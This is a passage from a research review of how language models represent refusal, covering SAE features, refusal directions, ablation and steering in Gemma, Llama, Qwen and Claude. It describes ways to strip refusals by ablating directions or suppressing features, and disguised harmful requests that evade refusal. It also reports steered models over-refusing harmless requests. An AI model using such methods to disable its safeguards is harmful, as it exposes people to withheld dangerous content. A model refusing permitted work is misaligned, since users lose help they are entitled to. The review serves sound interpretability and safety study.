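To separate harm from refusal, Yeo and colleagues repeated the selection for seven categories of harmful request, including fraud, physical harm and illegal activity. The common features are those selected in all seven categories, 7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama, and the rest are specific features. Suppressing the common features reduced refusals much more than suppressing the specific ones, even when the specific features came from the same category as the requests. In Llama, suppressing the specific features alone did little. Yeo and colleagues concluded that the common features control refusal more directly, and called them refusal features and the specific ones harm features.

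If harm features lead to refusal by activating refusal features, suppressing the first group should weaken the second. Yeo and colleagues measured this with a suppression rate:

suppression = (A − A′) / A

A is the activity of the refusal features in an ordinary run, and A′ is their activity when the harm features are suppressed. The researchers measured both at the closing markers of the chat template, where refusal features are most active. If A is 20 and A′ is 10.4, the suppression rate is 0.48. The researchers also compared the harm features with a random set 100 times as large, and recorded how much the probability of "I" fell.

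| Measure | Model | Harm features suppressed | Random features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression of refusal features | Gemma | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Suppression of refusal features | Llama | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Drop in probability of "I" | Gemma | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Drop in probability of "I" | Llama | 0.37 | 0.04 |

A suppression rate of 0.48 means that the refusal features lost about half of their activity, not that 48 percent of refusals disappeared. The rest of the activity must have had other sources, such as harm features that the search missed. The rate may also overstate what harm features ordinarily contribute, because the intervention multiplied their activity by a negative number. This goes further than switching them off and gives them values they never have in an ordinary run.

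The random set is a weaker control than its size suggests. Most SAE features are inactive on any given text, and multiplying an activation of zero by a negative number leaves it at zero. Unless the random set included only active features, most of it would have changed nothing. The chain from harm to refusal is probably real, because the gap between harm features and random ones is large, especially in Gemma, but a comparison with equally active features would be more convincing.

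### Legal terms in the chain

Some of the harm features recur in several categories, and their labels often concern violence, legal terminology or consequences. Yeo and colleagues suggest that a longer chain may lead from harm to legality, to consequences, and then to refusal. A feature close to prohibition would then be one of the links. But they didn't test this. They suppressed all the harm features for a category together, so the results would look much the same if the legal features contributed nothing.

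A few of the refusal features may also respond to restrictions. Yeo and colleagues print example passages for four of these features in Llama. One passage is about somebody who is normally allowed only one visit, and another is about illegal imports of counterfeit goods. The researchers interpret several of the features they show as representing caution or the need for approval. These examples are suggestive, but they cover only four features.

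Yeo and colleagues also compared feature activity without intervening on the features. They took harmful requests that had been reworded to look harmless and had GPT-4o restate them plainly. Where the model answered the disguised version but refused the plain one, refusal features were less active on the disguised version, by 73 percent in Gemma and 40 percent in Llama. Where the disguise failed, the differences were only 18 and 10 percent. The natural activity of these features therefore tracks refusal, which interventions with extreme values can't show.

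Some of the plain versions also added words about illegality. One disguised request was for a tool to create TikTok profiles and extract videos for data analysis, while the plain version described the data collection as "unauthorized" and "illicit". Refusal-feature activity was 91 percent lower on the disguised version. The added words might have activated the refusal features through a concept of prohibition, or they might have made a harmful purpose clear. An experiment that added "unauthorized" to requests without changing the task requested would help distinguish between these explanations.

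Finally, Yeo and colleagues set the selected features to positive values on 100 harmless instructions. Both models began to refuse, although large values made Llama's replies incoherent. This shows that the features are sufficient as a group to cause refusals, but not whether any single feature is.

### The circuit for harmful requests in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using 30 million sparse features. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features and whose links show each feature's estimated contribution to later ones.

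When a user asks Claude how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which in turn activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Other features mark the text as a conversation between a human and an assistant. Combined with the features for dangerous requests, they activate features for harmful requests and refusals, which promote "I", the word Claude usually starts a refusal with.

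The chain can start without an alarming word. Claude refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, but it will write one for either product separately. Neither word is about harm or prohibition, so the refusal must depend on what the model has learned about the combination.

One experiment separated the effect of a request's topic from the effect of the request itself. A user had disguised a request about a bomb, and Claude wrote the word "bomb" and began to answer. At that word, Lindsey and colleagues activated a feature for making a bomb, ten times as strongly as it was active later in the reply. Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. They also activated features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts, at a range of strengths. These never made refusal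 the most likely outcome, and raised its probability to 6 percent at most.

A feature for bans in general might behave like the feature for bombs in general. It would be active on the school's letter about its phone ban but have little effect on whether the model refuses to summarise the letter. A feature for requests to do something forbidden would be more likely to cause refusal. This is only an analogy from one conversation, but it suggests that researchers should check whether a prohibition feature is active only when someone asks for a forbidden thing or also when someone discusses it.

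Lindsey and colleagues also drew graphs for 200 harmful prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Claude refused, and they fell loosely into groups by meaning. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, fed into features for harmful requests of many kinds. This resembles the division between specific and common features in Gemma and Llama, although the method and model were different.

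The graphs describe the second network, which imitates Claude imperfectly, so they are hypotheses about Claude until an intervention confirms them. They also take the model's attention patterns as given and don't show why attention carries information to one place rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The circuit therefore shows one way Claude comes to refuse, and other refusals may arise differently.

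### Backup features

Models have backups for some of the features that contribute to refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of features that stop a refusal when removed together. Many of the features in these sets were inactive on the requests tested (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma). When the researchers removed only the active features, the models refused many of the requests again. Some of the inactive features had become active once others were gone, and had kept the refusal going.

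Switching off a single feature can mislead. For example, suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is at least 1. Feature A contributes 1.2, and feature B contributes nothing while A is active but 1.0 when A is off.

| Features removed | Refusal signal | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | Refusal |
| A | 1.0 | Refusal |
| B | 1.2 | Refusal |
| A and B | 0 | Answer |

Feature A normally produces the refusal and feature B is its backup, so removing either one alone doesn't change the reply. A researcher who tested them one at a time and looked only at the reply would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Measuring the strength of the refusal signal too would reveal A's contribution, because the signal drops from 1.2 to 1.0 when A is removed.

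Some of the backup activity can't be a response to harm. In Llama, 74 percent of the backup features became active on special tokens, nearly all of them on the marker that begins the text. That marker comes before the request, so activity there can't depend on what the user asks. These features may have replaced some general condition for refusing, or the intervention may have disturbed the model in a way that other features happened to offset. In Gemma, the backup features were active on a wider range of tokens.

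As a control, Prakash and colleagues removed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Out of 861 harmful requests, this stopped no refusals in Llama and only five in Gemma. The loss of refusals therefore depends on which features are removed, and is not just damage from removing that many.

Some of the Llama features have labels about legal or regulatory content. As with the legal features that Yeo and colleagues found, the researchers tested them only as part of a group, along with many features about unrelated matters such as finance. The labels are also unreliable. When three people used the labels and strongest examples to assign features to kinds of harm, only 13.42 percent of their answers matched the categories in which the features were active.

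Prakash and colleagues also raised the values of the backup features on harmless requests. At lower values, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful. At higher values, it called meditation illegal and refused to answer. Llama did not refuse, but produced garbled sentences containing "no". The mention of illegality may be only a familiar excuse, as may Gemma's reply about present continuous verbs when Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction.

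### Side effects of steering

Steering a feature can also change replies unrelated to the feature's apparent meaning. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more unsafe requests. They found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of a single refusal, raised them to see which increased refusals, and used the most effective one in their main tests.

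| Measure, in percent | No steering | Moderate steering | Stronger steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The steered model's lower scores on knowledge and arithmetic came from wrong answers, since O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which it refused a test question. On the multiple-choice test, it had become much more likely to choose option C. A smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B also increased refusals and lowered scores.

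The drop in test scores seems to come from holding a feature at a high value, whatever it represents. This makes it less likely that refusal is closely tied to the model's general abilities. The same refusal had also activated a feature for Western philosophy. Raising that feature made the model bring up philosophy in unrelated replies, and could lower test scores even more than raising the refusal feature did. The philosophy feature is another example of a feature that is active during a refusal without causing it.

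These side effects make a change in refusals harder to interpret. A model that has lost half its accuracy may refuse more or less often for reasons unrelated to the concept being studied. The damage varies with the method, though. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed their selected features, Gemma's arithmetic accuracy fell only from 62.2 to 60.1 percent, and Llama's rose slightly. Llama's largest loss was about 4 points, on science questions.

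*Single Feature Tips the Balance* (2025) describes a search for SAE features associated with answering harmful requests, answering safe ones, and triggering refusals. It reports that intervening on a single feature reduced refusals of harmless requests while preserving safety and general ability, and did better than earlier interventions on whole directions. If this result holds up, some refusals of harmless requests depend on a feature that refusals of harmful requests do not need.

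That would make over-refusal a good place to look for an effect of prohibition features. A feature that responds to any mention of a ban could cause mistaken refusals of harmless requests about rules, even if refusals of harmful requests depended mainly on harm. But the study's result concerns over-refusal in general and doesn't show that prohibition triggers it.

### The text used to train the SAE

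Researchers can switch on or off only the features that their SAE contains, and these depend heavily on its training text. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the activity of the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on text from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web pages and other documents, and the other on a million conversations with chatbots. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same amount of text.

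The researchers then tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction from each SAE's features. One feature from the conversation SAE matched the direction better than 32 features from the Pile SAE. It was active on the markers at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest feature in the Pile SAE was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seems to represent mentions of harm more than requests for it. Ablating the conversation feature reduced refusals more than ablating the Pile feature, and slightly more than ablating the refusal direction itself.

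This would hardly have shown up in the usual measures of SAE quality. On conversations, the Pile SAE still accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the model's activity, against 81 percent for the other SAE. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE of this size to learn a separate feature for them.

The text used to train the SAE mattered more than the model it was trained on. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. These results come from one small model and one SAE for each combination, but Yeo and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in Gemma. After further training on conversations, their SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98, up from 0.86.

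The same bias could affect searches for prohibition features. Ordinary documents contain many legal notices, news reports about bans and lists of rules, but few requests that an assistant must decline. An SAE trained on such documents could easily have a feature for the word "prohibited" and none for a request that the model isn't permitted to fulfil. If switching off the "prohibited" feature had no effect, that would be little evidence about how the model represents requests it must decline. Features can also differ between SAEs trained on the same text. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained from different random starting points share only about 30 percent of their features.

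## Refusals on grounds of policy, inability and missing information

Chat models decline some requests because a policy forbids them, some because the model can't do what the user asks, and some because the user has left something out. The replies can be almost identical. A model might say "I can't help with that" when asked for a forged prescription, when asked about a sound recording it can't hear, or when asked about a file the user forgot to attach. A prohibition feature might contribute to every kind of refusal if the model represents them all as one thing, roughly "not available". If the model represents them separately, the feature could affect its response to the prescription request but not to the recording request.

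### Directions for eleven kinds of request

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, compares eleven groups of prompts. Seven concern safety or content policy, including help with crimes, hate speech, inappropriate topics, and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. The other four come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with. They cover requests beyond the model's abilities (such as transcribing audio), requests that treat it as a person, questions without a definite answer, and requests with missing information.

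The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. For each group, they averaged the activity at a token just before the reply over 32 prompts that the model should decline, then subtracted the average over 32 harmless prompts. The table gives the cosine similarities between four of the resulting directions in Gemma.

| | Help with crimes | Inappropriate topics | Beyond the model's abilities | Missing information |
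|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 1 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.81 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Missing information | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 1 |

The eleven directions typically have similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs are nearly at right angles. Sampling error can't explain the differences, because directions built from separate samples of the same group had similarities of about 0.97 or more. A cluster analysis separated the seven safety and policy directions from the other four. So in Gemma, "forbidden" and "inappropriate" are nearly the same, while "inaccessible" is distinct but partly overlaps with them.

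Even this partial overlap may be exaggerated. The harmless prompts for ten of the eleven groups came from the same pool, so Joad and colleagues subtracted nearly the same average each time. Suppose the average activity is (1, 0, 0) on forbidden requests, (0, 1, 0) on impossible ones and (0, 0, 1) on harmless ones. The two kinds of declined request have nothing in common, but subtracting the harmless average gives the directions (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The shared pool can't account for all of the overlap, though, because a group of harmful requests from another collection, WildGuardMix, used the same pool, and its similarity to the missing-information direction is only 0.13.

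The directions may also represent the kind of request more than the refusal. Using a larger set of prompts, Joad and colleagues compared the usual direction, computed from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, with one computed from refused and answered harmless requests. All the requests used for the second direction are harmless, so only the refusal should differ. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of just 0.10. Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts and isn't a general axis of refusal.

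### When the steered model refuses everything

To test what the directions do, the researchers added each one while the models processed 200 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. They had chosen the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each kind. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92 percent of the harmful prompts and at least 93 percent of the harmless ones. Most directions had a similar effect in Llama and Qwen. The clearest exception was the missing-information direction in Qwen, which left both refusal rates at about half.

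Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob, since almost any of the directions turns refusal up for all prompts together. But a model that refuses nearly everything no longer distinguishes between requests, so the result says little about what causes its ordinary refusals. Suppose that a reply becomes a refusal once the activity along some shared refusal direction r has risen by 8. Adding a direction d of length 1 at strength α raises it by

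α × cos(d, r)

At a strength of 10, d needs a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r to cause a refusal. At a strength of 100, the top setting for Gemma, 0.08 is enough. At that strength, a direction for crime, one for unanswerable questions and one that only slightly overlaps with r would all look equally effective. The paper's appendix likewise describes the near-identical effects as a limit that the directions approach at high strength.

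At lower strengths, the directions differ. At a strength of 30, the seven safety and policy directions made Gemma refuse between 56 and 82 percent of the harmless prompts, compared with 38 to 40 percent for the other four. At 60, the ranges were 96 to 100 percent and 47 to 71 percent. The results at the lowest strength, 10, are harder to interpret because the reported refusal rates for harmless prompts are 20 to 29 percent, although the unsteered model was supposed to refuse half of them.

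The researchers also built directions from SAE features by averaging the ten features most associated with refusal in each group. Randomly chosen features had much weaker effects, so the refusals aren't a response to just any disturbance. But the features for crime requests made Llama refuse 98 percent of the harmless prompts and only 59 percent of the harmful ones. That would be surprising if these features represented the criminal nature of a request and Llama refused for that reason.

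Some of the refusals may not be refusals in the usual sense. WildGuard, the classifier that counted them, agreed with human annotators on 96.3 percent of the replies on which the annotators agreed with each other. When it disagreed with them, it tended to count requests for clarification as refusals. One such reply, to a question about where to take a friend for dinner, asked what food the friend liked. A model steered toward "missing information" may produce many replies like this without treating anything as prohibited.

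### The reasons in the replies

The directions differ more in the reasons the model gives for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the WildGuardMix direction replied that this would be illegal and immoral. When steered along the direction for requests beyond its abilities, it replied that it was a text-based AI without a body.

Joad and colleagues measured this using 25 harmful prompts per direction, all of which the unsteered model had refused. They had a language model classify the steered replies. The table shows the most common type of reply and its share.

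| Direction added | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | Harm or ethics, 88% | Harm or ethics, 92% | Harm or ethics, 100% |
| Inappropriate topics | Harm or ethics, 100% | Harm or ethics, 84% | Harm or ethics, 100% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Missing information | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |

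Every prompt in this test was harmful, and the models refused them all without steering. Steering could make Gemma attribute every refusal to its own limitations. The reason stated in a refusal is therefore poor evidence of its cause.

A direction might reflect the topics of its prompts rather than the grounds for declining them. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite the prompts to keep the topic but change the grounds, and built new directions from the rewritten prompts. In one case, harmful requests became requests beyond the model's abilities, and steering with the new direction raised the number of Gemma's refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. For three other rewritings, steering increased the number of replies giving the intended reason by only 4 to 7, and for two there was no increase.

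Joad and colleagues' conclusion that the directions mainly track the reason for refusal seems too strong, because only one rewriting in six had a large effect. They also compared the steered replies with the unsteered model's replies, not with replies steered along the original direction, so some of the change may come from steering itself rather than from the rewriting.

### Ablating one direction at a time

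Ablation is a better test of whether refusals on different grounds depend on the same thing, because it shows which refusals survive. The researchers removed each direction in turn and gave the models a pool of prompts from all eleven groups. These are the percentages of prompts that changed from refusal to non-refusal:

| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (WildGuardMix) | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
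| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Inappropriate topics | 2.2 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Missing information | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Described as a mixture of all eleven | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Most single directions had little effect, but the last one stopped most refusals in all three models. According to the paper, this is because refusals on different grounds share a core that a direction built from only one group does not capture.

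However, the paper's appendix gives a different origin for the figures in the last row. Qwen's 87.1 percent comes from a curated set of prompts from WildGuardMix alone. The figures for Llama and Gemma are the best of five attempts with prompts that the model had refused in clear, simple terms. Directions that actually drew equally on all eleven groups averaged 35.0 percent in Qwen, 37.9 in Llama and 45.8 in Gemma. These averages are higher than most of the single-group results but much lower than the figures in the last row.

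The curated WildGuardMix direction stopped 87.1 percent of refusals in Qwen, 60.5 percent in Llama and 75.8 percent in Gemma. The direction in the table's first row, built from the same number of prompts from the same collection, stopped 12.5, 14.1 and 1.8 percent. So the choice of prompts within a collection can matter more than how many grounds for refusal they cover. The more successful directions also all used the same set of harmless prompts, which the single-group directions did not use. Using one harmless set for every direction would show how much of the difference comes from mixing the grounds.

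The curated direction probably also explains a second inconsistency. Elsewhere the paper reports that removing a safety direction stops nearly all of Gemma's safety refusals, which is hard to square with 1.8 percent in the table. The appendix gives separate results for the curated direction on the two clusters of prompts:

| Model | Safety and policy refusals stopped | Inability and missing-information refusals stopped |
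|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 92.4% | 75.7% |
| Llama | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemma | 95.7% | 25.0% |

Gemma provides the paper's best evidence that refusals on different grounds have partly different causes. Removing one direction stopped nearly all its policy refusals but left three-quarters of the others. In Qwen, removing the same kind of direction stopped most refusals of both kinds, so the two seem to depend on something in common there. The Llama figures are less reliable, because the researchers chose its test prompts by what a Qwen model refused. Llama may have answered some of those prompts even with the direction in place, and they would still count as refusals stopped.

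### Features labelled "prohibited"

Joad and colleagues also looked in Gemma for SAE features that refusals on different grounds have in common. For each feature and each group of prompts, they computed

Δ = share of refused prompts on which the feature is active − share of answered prompts on which it is active

A feature active on 28 of 32 refused prompts and 4 of 32 answered ones has a Δ of 0.75. The researchers ranked the features by Δ for each of the eleven groups and compared the top 1,000. In each of the three layers they examined, 878 to 893 features were in the top 1,000 for every group.

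This very large overlap could exaggerate the size of the shared core. A feature that is never active at this token has a Δ of zero in every group. If fewer than 1,000 features have a positive Δ, features with a Δ of zero fill the rest of each list, and a sorting program may well pick the same ones every time. The ten highest-ranked features, which the researchers used for steering, are a more reliable guide to what the groups share.

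GPT-4 labeled top-ranked features from the 20 prompts that activated each one most, first separately and then again after the features were sorted into broader categories. Two of the features that recur across the groups have labels close to prohibition. Feature 1779 was labeled "Prohibited/illicit content" in the first round and "Harmful content creation requests" in the second. Feature 6768 was labeled "Policy-violating directives" and then "Disallowed or multimodal imperatives", where "multimodal" refers to requests involving images or sound. The labels changed too much between rounds to show that either feature represents prohibition rather than harm or inability.

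Other labels changed with the prompts that GPT-4 saw:

| Feature | Label from all prompts | Label from one group |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | Commissioned public-harm communications | Unsupported modality request (CoCoNot) |
| 7137 | Missing-input/external-content requests | Malware and doxxing requests (SORRY-Bench) |

The researchers take this as a sign that the features respond to different things in different contexts. A simpler possible explanation is that a feature tracks only whether the model will decline, since they read the activity at the token just before the reply, where a refusal may already be under way. Such a feature would be most active on harmful prompts in a collection of harmful requests, and on impossible ones in a collection of impossible requests, so GPT-4 would describe it as a harm feature in one case and an inability feature in the other.

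If so, the label "prohibited content" would describe the prompts that lead to a refusal rather than what the feature represents. The experiments don't settle this, because the researchers steered with averages of ten features and did not switch feature 1779 on or off alone. Rewriting a request so that the model declines it for a different reason would help distinguish the two possibilities, because a feature for declining should stay active while one for prohibited content should weaken.

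### Declining by default

Refusals for lack of knowledge can work differently from refusals of harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, because a "can't answer" circuit, a set of connected features that promote declining, is active unless something suppresses it. When a user asks about a familiar person or thing, features that respond to known names inhibit the circuit, and the model answers. Anthropic called this result counter-intuitive, since one might expect a model trained to continue text to need a special reason not to answer.

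Suppose the default signal has a strength of 1 and the model declines whenever the signal is above 0.5. A question about a famous footballer activates known-name features that subtract 0.8, which leaves 0.2, so the model answers. A question about an invented footballer doesn't activate those features, so the signal stays at 1 and the model declines. The model can decline without activating a feature for "unknown" or "unavailable", because it declines by default when it doesn't recognize the name.

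The circuit can also fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact that the user wants. The known-name features may still suppress the default refusal, and the model makes up an answer. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, this explains why models can state falsehoods about famous people while declining to answer questions about obscure ones.

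Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar mechanism with SAEs in Gemma 2. Some directions were active when the model recognised a person, film or other named thing, and others when it did not. Steering along these directions could make the chat model decline questions about things it recognised, or invent details about things it did not. The directions also disrupted the attention components that normally carry facts about the named thing to the end of the prompt. They may therefore affect whether the model has access to the facts as well as whether it declines.

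A prohibition feature has no obvious part in this mechanism. A question about an obscure footballer breaks no rule, and the model would decline it even if no feature for rules were active. If researchers ablated a prohibition feature and tested it only on questions like this one, they would probably find no effect, and they would learn nothing about the feature's role in policy refusals. They could also make the reverse error and label a feature in the default circuit as one for restriction, because it is active whenever Claude declines and many of the examples that activate it contain "I cannot".

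### A feature for the opening word

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied what happens when a small model declines a factual question or confabulates (confidently makes up an answer). Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 questions correctly, answered 402 wrongly and declined 147. It declined only questions about matters after the supposed end date of its training data. Nearly all the refusals began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

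Kazei found that SAE feature 2191 promotes "as" and its Chinese equivalent as the next word. The feature was active before every refusal, but also before 49 percent of the wrong answers. Kazei then added the feature's direction to 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, only at the last token before the reply. At a strength of 200, about an eighth of the typical length of the activation vector, none of the replies would have begun like a refusal. At 400, 11 would have, and at 750, all 30 would have.

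However, when Kazei let the model complete its replies at a strength of 750, only 30 percent were refusals. The rest began like refusals but then gave an answer, since "As of 2024" can introduce either a fact or an apology. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing its activity, led to refusals 37 percent of the time, and forcing it to begin with "No" led to refusals 27 percent of the time. The feature's effect on refusal therefore seems to come entirely from the opening word, although 30 questions are too few to rule out another contribution.

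One feature turned fewer than a third of the wrong answers into refusals, but measuring only the opening word would have made it appear to control refusal completely.

Another feature, 14034, promotes words such as "Sorry" and was active before 97 percent of the refusals, but the refusals did not open with an apology. Adding the feature's direction at the same strengths also produced no apologetic opening in 60 attempts. A feature's activity and the words it promotes may therefore be weak evidence of its effect.

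Kazei also subtracted a refusal direction, found with a linear probe, on 30 questions that the model had declined. At a moderate strength, the model still refused 12 of them. At a higher strength, it refused only 5 and answered 23 incorrectly. Subtracting random directions at the moderate strength left at least 29 of the 30 refusals in place, so the effect is specific to the refusal direction. Subtracting the refusal direction did not uncover hidden knowledge. By contrast, when researchers suppress refusals of harmful requests, models often produce the content that they had withheld. Policy refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge therefore differ in practice, even where they look alike in the model's activity.

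Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default, whereas Claude and Gemma 2 decline by default. Kazei found no feature that marked made-up answers as a group, which fits the idea that the model attempts an answer even when it lacks the fact. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude and declined 97.5 percent of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests that the default depends on how developers train a model after pretraining. If so, a feature that causes refusals for lack of knowledge in one model may have no counterpart in another.

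The refusal counts are somewhat uncertain because Qwen3-1.7B graded its own replies. A second model with web search classified 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers. A blind check of 60 replies from the steering experiments agreed with the original grades 85 percent of the time, and the disagreements did not favour either outcome. Kazei did not test whether the direction for declining unanswerable questions is the same as the one for refusing harmful requests. Both kinds of refusal could depend on the same opener feature in this model, or harmful requests could lead to a different opening.

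## Comparing models before and after chat training

Researchers compare the same model before and after chat training to find out where refusal comes from. One of the two main explanations is that the base model already has the concepts that refusal depends on, and chat training changes when those concepts become active and what they lead to. The other is that chat training creates a refusal mechanism that the base model lacks.

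On the first account, chat training could have caused the model to use prohibition features like those in GPT-2 when refusing requests. On the second, training could have left such features unchanged, with no effect on whether the model refuses.

### Base models that refuse

*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024) tested three base models (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B) on 100 harmful requests, formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48 percent of these requests on average, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions. Both versions refused only about 3 percent of harmless requests. So these models could already refuse selectively before chat training.

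The base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining text. The training text for a later Qwen model included instructions and output from earlier Qwen models. Gemma 2's developers also filtered its pretraining text for safety. LLaMA 1 is partial evidence against the transcript explanation, because its web text predates ChatGPT's release and it still refused about half of the requests. Pythia 12B, an older open model trained on the Pile, refused 13 percent. With a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused every request, often by replying that it was unable to help or didn't understand. A base model imitates the kind of text its prompt resembles, so its refusal rate depends heavily on how the prompt describes the situation.

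The researchers then took refusal directions from the chat models and applied them to the base models. In Gemma and Qwen, adding the direction raised refusals of harmful requests above 88 percent, and ablating it removed nearly all of them. These base models must therefore already be able to turn that direction into a refusal. In LLaMA 1, adding a direction also caused refusals, but ablation did little to stop them. In Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA 1, ablating the chat model's own direction stopped refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not.

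### Old features on new requests

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that chat training mostly reuses existing features and changes when they are active, which they call feature drift. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them to the chat versions. The share of variation in the models' activations that the SAEs did not explain rose by about 5 percent when the base models read conversations instead of ordinary documents, and by another 2 to 3 percent when the chat models replaced the base models.

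The SAEs might transfer this well simply because the two models' activity is similar. To test this, Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens where the base and chat activity had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about one in seven. Even there, the SAEs' reconstruction was closer to the chat activity than the base activity was. But of the features active in either model, only 10 to 50 percent were active in both.

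The test on refusal used Gemma 2 2B. For each SAE feature, the researchers subtracted its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, at the last token before the reply. They ranked the features by this difference, once with the chat model's activity and once with the base model's, and kept the top 64 from each ranking. They then combined each set to match the chat model's refusal direction r as closely as possible:

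r̂ = Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ, with each wᵢ ≥ 0, chosen to minimise |r − r̂|²

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. The two sets shared only 5 features. The safety score in the table is the share of replies to harmful requests that a trained classifier rated safe.

| Measure | Features picked from chat activity | Features picked from base activity |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of r̂ to r | 0.51 | 0.34 |
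| Safety score after ablating r̂ (1.0 before) | about 0.1 | about 0.7 |
| Harmless requests refused after adding r̂ | about 50% | under 5% |

With a cosine of 0.51, the 64 features account for 0.26 of r's squared length, because in a fit of this kind that share is the cosine squared. Nearly three-quarters of the refusal direction therefore lies outside the features. They still capture more of it than 64 random directions would. Gemma's activity has 2,304 numbers per token, so random directions would reach a cosine of only about √(64/2304), or 0.17, even if the weights could be negative.

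The strong effect of ablation is harder to explain. If the activity consisted only of the refusal direction at strength 1, removing a direction with a cosine of 0.51 to it would leave 1 − 0.51² = 0.74 of the signal. Yet the safety score fell as far as it did when the researchers removed r itself. Since they removed r̂ at every layer, the losses may have added up until the signal was too weak to cause a refusal. r̂ may also contain other components that refusal depends on, as the work on concept cones would suggest. Either way, the experiment shows that a combination of old features can control refusal, but not that refusal consists of them.

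The comparison between the two sets also has limits. Features picked from chat activity controlled refusal only when there were at least 32 of them. The combination of 32 had a cosine of 0.44 with r. The combination of 16 had a cosine of 0.37, close to the 0.34 of the base-picked set, and did not control refusal. The base-picked features may have failed just because their combination was less similar to r. The prompts also differed, because the chat model received its chat template and the base model received only a line break after the request. Some features could have been inactive in the base model because the template was missing. Running both models on the same template would show how much of the drift comes from training.

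An SAE with 65,536 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space can also rebuild almost any vector if it uses enough of them, including a vector newly created by chat training. The meaning of the features therefore matters as much as the fit, but Galichin and colleagues do not report what the 64 features respond to. One of them could be a prohibition feature. The results do not fully support their broader claim that refusal comes from existing features rather than new representations. Their conclusion is more careful and describes feature drift as "more complete, though not exhaustive".

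### The refusal direction during OLMo-3's training

Reblitz-Richardson argues that refusal is mostly new in the chat model. Ai2 published many intermediate versions of OLMo-3 7B, so researchers can follow a direction through training. The base model's nearest equivalent of the refusal direction is the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the decision token. This difference has a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction.

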